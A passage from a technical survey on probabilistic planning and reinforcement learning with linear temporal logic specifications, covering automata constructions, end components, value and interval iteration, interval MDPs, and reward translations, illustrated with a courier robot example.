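*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but only if each letter is guessed before it is read. If a process produces a or b with probability ½ each, the true satisfaction probability is 1, because every sequence is in the automaton's language. In the product, however, the policy has to make the guesses. The probability of guessing n letters in a row correctly is (½)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows,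 so the product gives a satisfaction probability of 0.

Errors of this kind can only make the result too low, because an accepting run always belongs to a trace that satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton *good for MDPs* if the best probability in the product equals the true best probability for every finite MDP. Deterministic automata always qualify, and in Hahn and colleagues' experiments, nondeterministic automata built from random formulas often did too.

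**Limit-deterministic Büchi automata** allow choices only where they can be made safely. They have an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic part that contains all the accepting states. To accept a trace, the automaton must jump to the deterministic part, and it can't go back. For F G h, the initial part needs one state, which loops on every label. The jump leads to an accepting state that loops on h and rejects the trace as soon as the robot leaves home.

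*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) adds each jump to the product as an extra action that changes the automaton state with probability 1 and leaves the world as it is. The courier can wait to jump until it is at home and intends to stay, so it doesn't have to predict any random event. More generally, a run in a finite MDP eventually settles, with probability 1, into an end component, a part of the model where the agent can stay forever while visiting every state in that part again and again. The agent can put off the jump until then.

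Not every limit-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs, but the usual constructions produce ones that are. Hahn and colleagues point out that jumps are harder for learning agents than for planners. A planner can identify the right jump by working backwards from the accepting states, whereas a learner has to try jumps and may be unable to undo a bad one. They propose "slim" automata, which have at most two successors for each label.

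| Automaton | Formulas covered | Worst-case number of states | Safe to combine with an MDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite | co-safe LTL, LTLf | double exponential | yes |
| Deterministic Büchi | some of LTL | double exponential | yes |
| Deterministic Rabin | all of LTL | double exponential | yes |
| Nondeterministic Büchi | all of LTL | single exponential | not always |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | all of LTL | double exponential | yes, with the usual constructions |

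### How large the automaton gets

The size of the automaton matters because it multiplies the size of the model. A map with 10,000 states and an automaton with 433 states give a product with up to 4.33 million.

Formula progression shows where the double exponential comes from. Every rewritten formula combines parts of the original with "and" and "or". If n of these parts are not themselves an "and" or an "or", a truth table for them has 2ⁿ rows, so there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) different combinations. A nondeterministic automaton can guess one set of parts to satisfy, which takes about 2ⁿ states, but a deterministic one must keep track of all the alternatives at once. The courier's formula has six parts (G ¬x, ¬x, F(g ∧ F h), g, F h and h), so the bound is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion states, although the actual automaton has only four.

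For a formula of length n, Esparza and colleagues construct Rabin and limit-deterministic automata with 2^(2^O(n)) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. This is the best possible growth rate for either kind. Hasanbeig and colleagues call limit-deterministic automata "much more succinct" than Rabin automata, but they say the exponential saving applies only to formulas with no U inside a G. For the rest of LTL, they expect the two kinds to be nearly the same size.

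Every method for MDPs takes double-exponential time in the worst case. Markov chains are easier because they have no choices left to make. Baier and colleagues translate LTL into families of small automata with only single-exponential growth. Their polynomial-time algorithm calculates probabilities for some of these families, but only on Markov chains, so it could check a fixed finite-memory policy but not find the best one.

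In practice, the result depends heavily on the formula. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, measured automata from Owl, a widely used translator, before and after applying their own method for removing states:

| Formula pattern | n | Propositions | States from Owl | After reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinitely often, a and then b exactly n steps later | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 64, 128, 256 | 64, 128, 256 |
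| infinitely often, at least one of n signals changes | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 17, 21, 25 | 10, 12, 14 |
| after each message, an acknowledgement is eventually sent and arrives within n steps | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 69, 133, 261 | 17, 19, 21 |
| chain of n nested "untils" | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 44, 150, 433 | 23, 56, 249 |

Owl took less than six seconds for each of these. The first two rows also show why the bounds use the length of the formula rather than the number of propositions. The first pattern always has two propositions, but its automaton doubles in size with each extra X. Each step of the second pattern adds a proposition but only four states. However, each new proposition doubles the number of possible labels, and so the number of entries in a full transition table.

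The first pattern, GF(a ∧ Xⁿ b), is hard for a deterministic automaton, which must record at which of the last n steps a was true. For formulas of the form GF φ with φ co-safe, Weinhuber and colleagues avoid this with an automaton that lets the agent pick one occurrence of a, count n steps and check for b. If b is missing, the agent starts again, and a wrong pick wastes only one attempt because infinitely many remain. This automaton has n + 1 states, so 11 for n = 10, compared with 1,024 for the reduced Owl automaton.

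Building automata for finite traces is often manageable too. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used Spot, another translator, on 1,145 benchmark problems from a synthesis competition, and automaton construction exceeded the 300-second limit on only 30 of them. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) speeds up Spot for formulas in the obligation class, which includes the courier's task.

A newer approach brings the advantages of finite automata to all of LTL. Finite automata have a unique smallest version that is easy to compute, while automata for infinite traces generally don't. In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) translate LTL into LTLf+, a logic that applies LTLf formulas to the finite beginnings of an infinite trace. An LTLf+ formula can require that some, every, infinitely many or all but finitely many beginnings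 satisfy an LTLf formula, or combine these requirements. For the courier, every beginning must satisfy G ¬x and some beginning must satisfy F(g ∧ F h). Each part gets its own finite automaton, which a program can shrink before combining it with the others. The worst case is still double exponential, and the paper proves the translation correct but doesn't measure how large the automata are in practice.

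## Computing the best policy when the probabilities are known

Whether a run of the product MDP meets the acceptance condition depends on which states it visits infinitely often. A planner doesn't have to maximise the probability of this condition directly. It can first find the parts of the product where the agent can stay and meet the condition with probability 1, and then maximise the probability of ever reaching one of them:

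1. Build the product of the MDP and the automaton.
2. Find its maximal end components.
3. Mark those that satisfy the acceptance condition.
4. Compute a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a marked component.

Only the last step uses the sizes of the probabilities. The others need to know only which transitions are possible.

### Finding the end components

An end component consists of a set of states and at least one action for each, such that an agent using only those actions never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. It is *maximal* if no larger end component contains it.

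A program can find the maximal end components by deleting everything else:

- Divide the states into groups within which every state can reach every other.
- Delete each action that may lead out of its group, and then each state that has no actions left.
- Repeat until nothing changes.

In the courier's product, (home, delivered) and (store, delivered) start out in the same group, because the robot can go back and forth between them. The other three reachable states are groups of their own. The first round deletes "short" and "long" everywhere, since both may end in the stairwell. It also deletes (store, collected), whose only action leads to another group. The robot can now no longer get from (home, delivered) to (store, delivered), so the second round separates these two states and deletes the second. Three end components remain:

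| End component | Action | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| (home, not collected) | wait | no |
| (home, delivered) | wait | yes |
| (stairwell, fallen) | stay | no |

Under a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains at least one accepting state. Under a Rabin condition, it is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. For Rabin conditions, checking only the maximal end components can miss a solution. Suppose the short route were perfectly safe and the task were F G h. Home and store would form one maximal end component, which is not accepting because it contains an "away" state. The smaller component of waiting at home is accepting. The program therefore takes each pair in turn, removes its Fin states, and looks for maximal end components in the rest.

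### Why accepted runs end in accepting components

Suppose that a run under an arbitrary policy takes action a in state s infinitely often, and that this action leads to s′ with probability p > 0. The probability that n attempts in a row all miss s′ is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so with probability 1 the run also visits s′ infinitely often. The actions that the run uses infinitely often therefore never lead out of the set of states that it visits infinitely often. The run also travels between any two of these states infinitely often, so each can reach every other. These states and actions form an end component.

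The exceptions have total probability 0. In one, the courier takes the long route forever and is still at home every time. This run uses only "home" and "long", which aren't an end component because "long" can lead elsewhere.

The acceptance condition depends only on the states that a run visits infinitely often, so with probability 1, a run is accepted exactly when the end component it settles into is accepting.

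Conversely, an agent inside an accepting end component can always succeed. If it keeps choosing at random among the component's actions, it visits every state there infinitely often with probability 1. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, credit this result to Luca de Alfaro's 1998 thesis. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that every accepting end component contains a simple one with exactly one action per state, so a deterministic memoryless policy on the product is also enough.

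The policy must also specify what the agent does after it reaches an accepting component, because staying there isn't enough to satisfy the task. If the short route were safe and the task were G F g, home and store would form an accepting component, but a robot that waited at home forever would stay in that component and still fail.

The best satisfaction probability is therefore the best probability of reaching an accepting end component.

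### What the graph settles

The agent may be certain to succeed even before it reaches an accepting component. At (store, collected), for example, the courier only has to go back and wait. The states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1 form the *almost-sure winning set*. One can find it as follows:

1. Delete every state from which no path leads to an accepting component.
2. Delete every action that may lead to a deleted state.
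3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Each remaining state has a path to an accepting component that the agent follows with positive probability. If the agent strays from the path, it is still in a remaining state and can try again, so it eventually reaches an accepting component with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues note that graph algorithms can compute the almost-sure winning set in less than quadratic time.

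For the courier, the first round deletes (stairwell, fallen), which also removes both routes from home. Before collection, the robot can then only wait, so the next round deletes (home, not collected). The other three states remain. The winning set depends only on which probabilities are zero, so the result would be the same if the long route carried a one-in-a-million risk of a fall. If the long route carried no risk, (home, not collected) would belong to the winning set, because the robot could repeat that route until it reached the store.

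The graph also shows which states make success impossible. Only the remaining states need numerical computation, and the courier example has just one, (home, not collected).

### The reachability equations

Let V(s) be the best probability of success from state s. It is 1 in the almost-sure winning set and 0 where success is impossible. Everywhere else,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

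Write V for the value of (home, not collected). Its three actions are "wait", "short" and "long", and the store has value 1, so

V = max{V, 0.8, 0.5V + 0.45}.

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation. If V = 0.95, for instance, "short" gives 0.8, "long" gives 0.925 and "wait" gives 0.95, so the maximum equals V. The true value is the smallest solution, 0.9.

In every MDP, the smallest solution of the equations gives the best probability of success. Let Vₙ be the best probability of success within n steps, so V₀ is 0 outside the winning set. Putting Vₙ into the right-hand side of the equations gives Vₙ₊₁. Any solution is at least as large as V₀. If it is at least as large as Vₙ, it is also at least as large as Vₙ₊₁, because increasing values on the right never decreases those on the left. Every solution is therefore at least as large as the limit of the Vₙ, which is the best probability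 of ever succeeding. That limit is also a solution, so it is the smallest one, called the *least fixed point*.

The larger solutions come from the "wait" loop. If we set the robot's chance of success to 1, waiting a step leaves it at 1, so the equation holds even though the robot gets no closer to the store. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) uses the term "spurious fixpoint" for this kind of wrong value.

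The loop can also spoil the policy after the program has found the right value. At V = 0.9, "long" gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.45 = 0.9, and "wait" gives 0.9 as well. Both attain the maximum, but a robot that always waits never succeeds. The program must choose a maximising action that also makes progress towards the target. (Where several policies are equally likely to succeed, costs can decide between them, as in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011).)

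### Three ways to solve the equations

**Linear programming** replaces each maximum by one inequality per action and minimises the sum of the values. For the courier, the program is:

minimise V, subject to V ≥ V, V ≥ 0.8 and V ≥ 0.5V + 0.45.

The inequality for "wait" holds for every V, and the last one requires V ≥ 0.9, so the minimum is 0.9. Spurious solutions don't affect the result here because minimising selects the least solution.

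**Policy iteration** starts with any policy, computes its values, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If the courier's initial policy is to take the short route, its value is 0.8. Trying the long route once, then the short route if necessary, would give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the policy switches to "long". The new policy's value is 0.9, and the procedure stops because no other action improves on it.

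**Value iteration** computes V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on. With the store's value set to 1, the courier's sequence is 0, 0.8, 0.85, 0.875, 0.8875, … The third number, 0.85, is the courier's best chance of reaching the store within two steps, which it gets by trying the long route first and then the short one if it is still at home. Each further step halves the distance to 0.9, so the sequence never reaches it.

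A program therefore needs a rule for stopping. For years, tools stopped when the values barely changed from one iteration to the next. Suppose the long route took many more tries on average, with probabilities of 0.999 for staying at home, 0.0009 for the store and 0.0001 for the stairwell. The best value is still 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9. But value iteration now gives 0, 0.8, 0.8001, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.001 reports about 0.8 and might recommend the short route.

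*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case. The agent either moves along one of two chains of n states, with a 1/2 chance of returning to the start at each step, or jumps to the end of a chain for a 1/2 chance of winning. The lowest and highest possible probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. For n = 20, two leading tools that used this stopping rule returned 0.247 and 0.500 instead.

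Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but rounding and the solvers' tolerances cause similar errors. On the same model, the commercial solver Gurobi gave correct answers only up to n = 18 and policy iteration only up to n = 20. Computing with exact fractions avoids these errors but takes longer.

### Bounds from both sides

A more reliable method, called *interval iteration* or bounded value iteration, runs a second iteration from above. The lower sequence Lₙ starts from 0, and the upper sequence Uₙ starts from 1 wherever success is possible. The true value always lies between Lₙ and Uₙ, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough.

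On the courier, the upper sequence at first doesn't move, because max{1, 0.8, 0.95} = 1. The "wait" loop has to go:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.8875 |
| Upper bound with "wait" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound without "wait" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.9125 | 0.90625 |

In general, the program *collapses* each maximal end component outside the target into a single state and keeps only the actions that can leave it. This doesn't change the values, because the agent can move between any two states of the component with probability 1, so they all have the same value, and staying there forever never reaches the target. A component without exits has value 0. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states that without end components, the equations have a unique solution, and value iteration converges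 to it from any starting point.

After n steps the courier's gap is 0.3 / 2ⁿ, which falls below one in a million at step 19. With the patient version of the long route, reaching that precision takes about 12,200 steps. *Sound value iteration* can be much faster, because it also uses the probability that the outcome is still open. If the robot keeps taking the patient route, each step from home brings it to the store with probability 0.0009 and leaves it at home with probability 0.999. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 0.0009 + 0.999V, which gives 0.9 immediately. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar example in which interval iteration needs 682 steps and sound value iteration needs one. With several undecided states, the method gives only bounds on the value, and choices between actions complicate it further.

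*Optimistic value iteration* first runs the ordinary method from below and uses the result to guess an upper bound. Hartmanns and colleagues tested all these methods on 80 benchmark problems, with 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each. These are some of the results for the tool Storm:

| Method | Solved correctly | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 |
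| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, without optimisations | 47 | 1 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | 25 | 0 |

Computing bounds from both sides thus added little running time here, although ordinary value iteration was usually the fastest. The bounds are still only reliable if the code is correct. In a second tool, mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in the collapsing step. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, address this risk with a machine-checked proof that covers everything from the definition of an MDP to the rounding of individual numbers. Their program is competitive with leading tools.

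### Complexity, tools and model sizes

LTL planning takes double-exponential time because of the formula. For a fixed formula, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) notes that the time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. Linear programming achieves this bound, whereas value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time when there is no discounting. In practice, however, Hartmanns and colleagues find that linear programming almost always performs worse than the other two.

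The best-known tools, PRISM and Storm, both use value iteration by default, according to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). A user describes the model in a high-level language, and the tool generates the states and transitions. Storm is open source, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows how to extend it with short Python programs.

Building the model can take longer than solving it. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) presents a research tool for a related problem, comparing the probabilities of several executions. The tool took 35 minutes on a model with about 2 million states, but less than one minute of that came after the model was built. On a model with over 4 million states, it timed out while building the model. The number of transitions also matters, because a model with a few thousand states can have millions of them.

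### When the probabilities are known only roughly

Transition probabilities often come from measurements or from samples, which give a range and not an exact number. An *interval MDP* gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. The planner then looks for the policy with the best guarantee:

max over policies π of min over models M of the probability that a run satisfies φ,

where M ranges over all the MDPs that fit the bounds. In effect, an adversary, usually called "nature", chooses the probabilities.

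Suppose someone has often observed the courier on the short route but rarely on the long one:

| Action at home | Home | Store | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.18–0.22 |
| long | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.02–0.1 |

In the worst case for the long route, each outcome first gets its lower bound. These add up to 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 goes to the worst outcomes first. The stairwell gets 0.08, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.1. Home gets the other 0.2 and reaches 0.6, so the store stays at 0.3. Repeating the long route then succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, while the short route guarantees 0.78. Trying the long route once and then the short one guarantees only 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.768. The robot should now take the short route, although the long one was better with the exact probabilities used so far, by 0.9 to 0.8.

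Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every state and action at each step. According to Badings and colleagues, reachability stays solvable in polynomial time if the set of possible distributions is convex, as it is with intervals, and nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for others.

For full LTL, the analysis depends on whether any interval includes zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *stable* if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. Nature can then change the probabilities but not the graph, so the end components and the almost-sure winning set are the same as in an ordinary MDP. Only the reachability step has to treat nature as an adversary, and automata that are good for MDPs are still safe to use. If the courier's risk on the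 long route ranged from 0 to 0.1, the model would be unstable, because nature could remove the transition to the stairwell.

Reduction to reachability can fail in unstable models. In Bahmani and colleagues' counterexample, the agent chooses between two actions:

- Action b reaches the almost-sure winning set with probability 1/3 and otherwise fails.
- After action a, nature can send the agent back to where it started. Doing so forever would satisfy the specification, so nature must eventually let the agent go on, and the agent then wins with probability at least 2/3.

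The best policy is always to choose a, which guarantees 2/3. But a planner that maximises the probability of reaching the almost-sure winning set chooses b, because if the agent chooses a, nature can keep it out of that set forever. Unstable models must therefore be solved as games between the agent and nature. They also need deterministic automata or "good-for-games" automata, whose choices must work against any opponent while depending only on the past.

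Bahmani and colleagues tested their methods for stable models on two examples, a drone and a spacecraft. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. The numerical step took most of the time, and finding the end components took relatively little. Formulas such as F G reach ∧ G ¬deadlock were among the slowest.

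### Transitions to sets of states

Sometimes we don't even know a range for a probability. Yu and colleagues consider a robot on a map of hexagonal cells, where its exact position within a cell is unknown. If it faces east and drives forward, it moves correctly with probability 0.8, but this may put it in either of two neighbouring cells, and we don't know how likely each one is. It drifts into each of two other cells with probability 0.1.

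Their model, an *MDP with set-valued transitions*, assigns probabilities to sets of states. Here the set of the two eastern cells has probability 0.8, and each of the other cells forms a set of its own. Nature chooses the state within a set, so the reachability equation becomes

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, Θ) · min{V(s′) : s′ in Θ},

where T(s, a, Θ) is the probability of the set Θ. The worst case is easy to compute, because it is just the lowest value in each set.

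Yu and colleagues replace end components with a *winning region*, a set of states from which the agent can visit accepting states infinitely often with probability 1 whatever nature does. Ordinary end components don't work in this model because an arrow from a state to each member of a set would imply that the agent can reach them all, but nature may never choose some of them. To find the winning region, they start with all accepting states and repeatedly remove those from which the agent can't guarantee another visit to a remaining one. Robust value iteration then gives the best guaranteed probability of reaching the region.

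Yu and colleagues state that this number is also the best guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula. A counterexample from Bahmani and colleagues, adapted to use sets, shows that this isn't always true. In the adapted version, the agent starts in an accepting state, and action a leads to a set containing that state and a lottery that the agent wins with probability 2/3. Always choosing a guarantees a 2/3 probability of satisfying the formula. But the starting state is outside the winning region, and the best guaranteed probability of reaching that region is 1/3, achieved by choosing action b. So the method's answer is a valid guarantee, but a better one may exist.

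In the case study, the robot must visit three groups of base stations infinitely often and never enter an obstacle. The limit-deterministic automaton has 4 states and the product has 800, 509 of them in the winning region. The guaranteed probability is 0.85. In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the robot carried out the task 868 times. The simulations drew probabilities from the sets at random rather than adversarially, so they test typical behaviour more than the worst case.

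The choice of automaton affected the running time. A Rabin automaton for the same task has 8 states, which doubles the number of product states. On the largest map, computing the policy took 289 seconds with the limit-deterministic automaton (3,200 product states) and 748 seconds with the Rabin automaton (6,400).

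## Turning a specification back into rewards

The methods described so far need the transition probabilities, or at least some limits on them. An agent without this information can learn from experience, but most learning algorithms need a reward at each step. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the best return that can follow action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

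r + γ max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′).

If every reward is 0, nothing distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy. The designer translates the specification into an automaton, forms the product MDP, attaches rewards to its transitions, and runs an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning on the result. This does not require knowing P, because the learner only has to update the automaton's state after each label it observes. The hard part is choosing the rewards so that the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

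### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. It has a set of states U, an initial state u₀, a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state after each transition of the MDP, and a function δᵣ that gives the reward for that transition. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced these machines in 2018. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with only one state.

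For the courier, the four automaton states can serve as U. The machine outputs 1 when its state changes from "collected" to "delivered", and 0 at every other step. Pairing the machine's state with the robot's location gives a product MDP with an ordinary reward function, so standard algorithms apply.

After the delivery, however, this machine outputs 0 whatever happens, so the robot loses nothing by going out again and falling. The designer can end each trial at the delivery, or give a reward of 1 − γ for every step spent in "delivered". These rewards add up to 1 if the robot stays at home forever, and to less on average if it risks a fall.

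Tasks on finite traces are easier to turn into rewards than tasks on infinite runs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent a reward only at the end of an episode, according to whether its automaton has accepted the trace, and proves that such rewards recover the satisfaction probabilities. An infinite run has no last step, so the designer has to give rewards along the way and decide how to add them up.

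### One discount factor is not enough

Suppose the courier earns 1 on delivery and the trial ends there. One attempt by the short route has an expected return of 0.8γ, while repeating the long route gives 0.45γ / (1 − 0.5γ). The long route wins only if

0.45 / (1 − 0.5γ) > 0.8, which means γ > 0.875.

For any smaller discount factor, the agent prefers a success probability of 0.8 to one of 0.9. A reward of 1 − γ for each step after the delivery leads to the same threshold.

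A designer might simply choose γ = 0.99. But suppose the long route gets the robot out of the house with probability p per step, still with odds of nine to one for the store against the stairwell. Its success probability is 0.9 for every positive p, while the condition on the discount factor becomes 1 − γ < p / (8(1 − p)):

| Chance of leaving home per step | Store | Stairwell | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
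| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9861 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.9987 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.99987 |

As p approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1, so no single discount factor below 1 works for all transition probabilities. The learner also doesn't know which value of p applies.

### From Rabin pairs to a sink state

The first surrogate rewards for full LTL had a different problem. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) started from a deterministic Rabin automaton and set up a separate learning problem for each pair (Fin, Inf), with a positive reward in the Inf states, a negative one in the Fin states and 0 elsewhere. Its theorem covered only tasks that some policy can satisfy with probability 1. For these tasks, maximising the reward for at least one of the pairs produces such a policy,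 if γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. The opposite corner is forbidden, and the robot must eventually settle in either of the other two cells. The action "go" takes it to the neighbouring cell in its row with probability p and to the one in its column otherwise, and "rest" leaves it where it is. Going once and then resting always succeeds.

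Each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two permitted cells. If the robot lands in the other one, the rewards make it move again, which may take it into the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, its success probability x satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x, so x = 2/3 for either pair, although the robot could succeed with probability 1.

The other counterexample has only one pair, and its Fin set is empty, so there are no negative rewards. It works because rewards accumulate with every visit, whereas a Büchi condition requires only that the visits never stop. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making them at every step and otherwise never makes any. The first always satisfies the specification but has an average reward of 0.1, against 0.5 for the second.

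In 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening based a reward on a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which removes the choice between pairs. The agent receives a fixed positive reward in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. According to Alur and colleagues, this reward scheme doesn't always preserve optimality when the discount factor is below 1.

Hahn and colleagues use the same kind of automaton but pose a reachability problem instead of counting visits. They add a sink state t to the product. Every accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise to wherever it led before. The agent maximises its probability of reaching t. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, because the chance of avoiding the sink k times in a row is ζᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

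A run may also reach t after a few accepting transitions, even though it would later have failed the specification. For a given policy, this raises the probability of reaching t above the true success probability by at most (1 − ζ) · f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final component. If (1 − ζ) · f is smaller, for every policy, than the gap between the best success probability and the next best, the policy most likely to reach t is also the best one for the specification. A large enough ζ therefore exists, but both f and the gap depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

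The courier is an easy case because, once it has delivered, it can reach t with certainty by waiting. Its best probability of reaching t is therefore 0.9 for every ζ. In theory, any ζ also works when the specification can be satisfied with probability 1, which was true of 19 of the 21 models in the experiments.

In practice, ζ can matter even then. In one test model, the learner chose between two chains of states. The first had accepting transitions throughout but ended in failure, and the second had none until it reached success. A failing chain with 20 accepting transitions leads to t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. For ζ = 0.5 this is 0.999999, which a learner can hardly tell from 1. With 20,000 episodes, Q-learning gave the two chains equal values at low ζ. Its estimate for the failing chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

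*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) makes the feedback more frequent by rewarding every accepting transition. It proves that the expected total reward, multiplied by 1 − ζ, equals the probability of reaching t in the original construction. The two methods therefore rank policies the same way and need the same threshold.

### Two discount factors

Without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck in the courier's "wait" loop if its estimates start at 1, just as the upper bounds in interval iteration did. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to the sink construction and propose discounting that depends on the state:

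| | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting states | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| All other states | 0 | γ |

The discount factors γ and γ_B both approach 1, but γ must do so faster, so that (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) tends to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of each policy then tends to the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

The policy that makes an accepting visit every ten steps shows why two discount factors help. With a single factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 per visit, its value is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.10. The policy that succeeds half the time has a value of 0.5, so the agent wrongly prefers it. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values used in the paper's experiments, the reliable policy's value rises to about 0.99 because the nine steps between visits are barely discounted.

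In the courier example, these factors give the long route a value of 0.89997, very close to its true success probability. But if the robot's probability of leaving home were below about 0.00008 per step, even γ = 0.99999 would favour the short route. The paper proves that a sufficient discount factor exists for every MDP, but finding one requires knowing how far apart the policies' success probabilities are.

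Later constructions have similar conditions. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) observes that earlier authors usually proved only that suitable parameters exist, or gave unnecessarily strict bounds. It gives tighter bounds and shows how to choose the parameters, given some knowledge of the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that a suitable reward bound and discount factor exist, under an assumption common to this line of work. It describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

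When the agent also has an ordinary reward to earn, more than one parameter has to meet a threshold. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) gives a Büchi condition priority over a discounted reward. This requires a large enough weight on the condition, and then a ζ close enough to 1 for that weight. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses average rewards instead, but it also needs one parameter to be small enough and a second, negative parameter to be low enough given the value of the first.

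### Why discounted rewards always need a threshold

Alur and colleagues prove that a better-designed reward machine wouldn't help. They call a translation *optimality-preserving* if it produces a reward from the states, actions, labels and specification, without using P, and if, for every P, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. No such translation to discounted rewards exists, even when the specification is only to reach a single target.

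The proof uses a choice between two actions. "Jump" leads straight to the target, perhaps with some risk of a dead end. "Queue" leads to a waiting state, from which the agent may move to the target at each step.

1. Suppose that jumping is safe and the queue never moves. Jumping succeeds and queueing fails, so any correct reward must give jumping a higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t together make a difference of less than ε/2.
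3. Now let the queue move, but so slowly that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The return from queueing hardly changes, so it stays below the return from jumping.
4. Queueing now reaches the target with probability 1. If jumping carries even a tiny risk, queueing is the better policy, but the reward still favours jumping.

The argument never uses the machine's finite memory, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the whole history. It applies only when a single reward and discount factor are chosen in advance for every P, so it is consistent with the result of Bozkurt and colleagues, whose discount factor may depend on P.

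Learning usually produces policies that are only nearly optimal, so Alur and colleagues call a reduction *robust* if every policy with a return close enough to the best also has close to the best probability of satisfying the specification. They show that no robust reduction from safety specifications to discounted rewards exists, even if the designer may modify the MDP, as long as each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old one. Small changes in P have only a small effect on discounted returns, but they can change which policy is safest.

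### Average rewards and the petrol station

The *limit-average reward* is the average reward per step as the run's length goes to infinity. Finite delays don't matter, because no finite beginning of a run affects this average. For reachability, a machine can output 0 until the agent reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards. The average is then 1 on successful runs and 0 on the others, so its expected value equals the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues show that safety works similarly.

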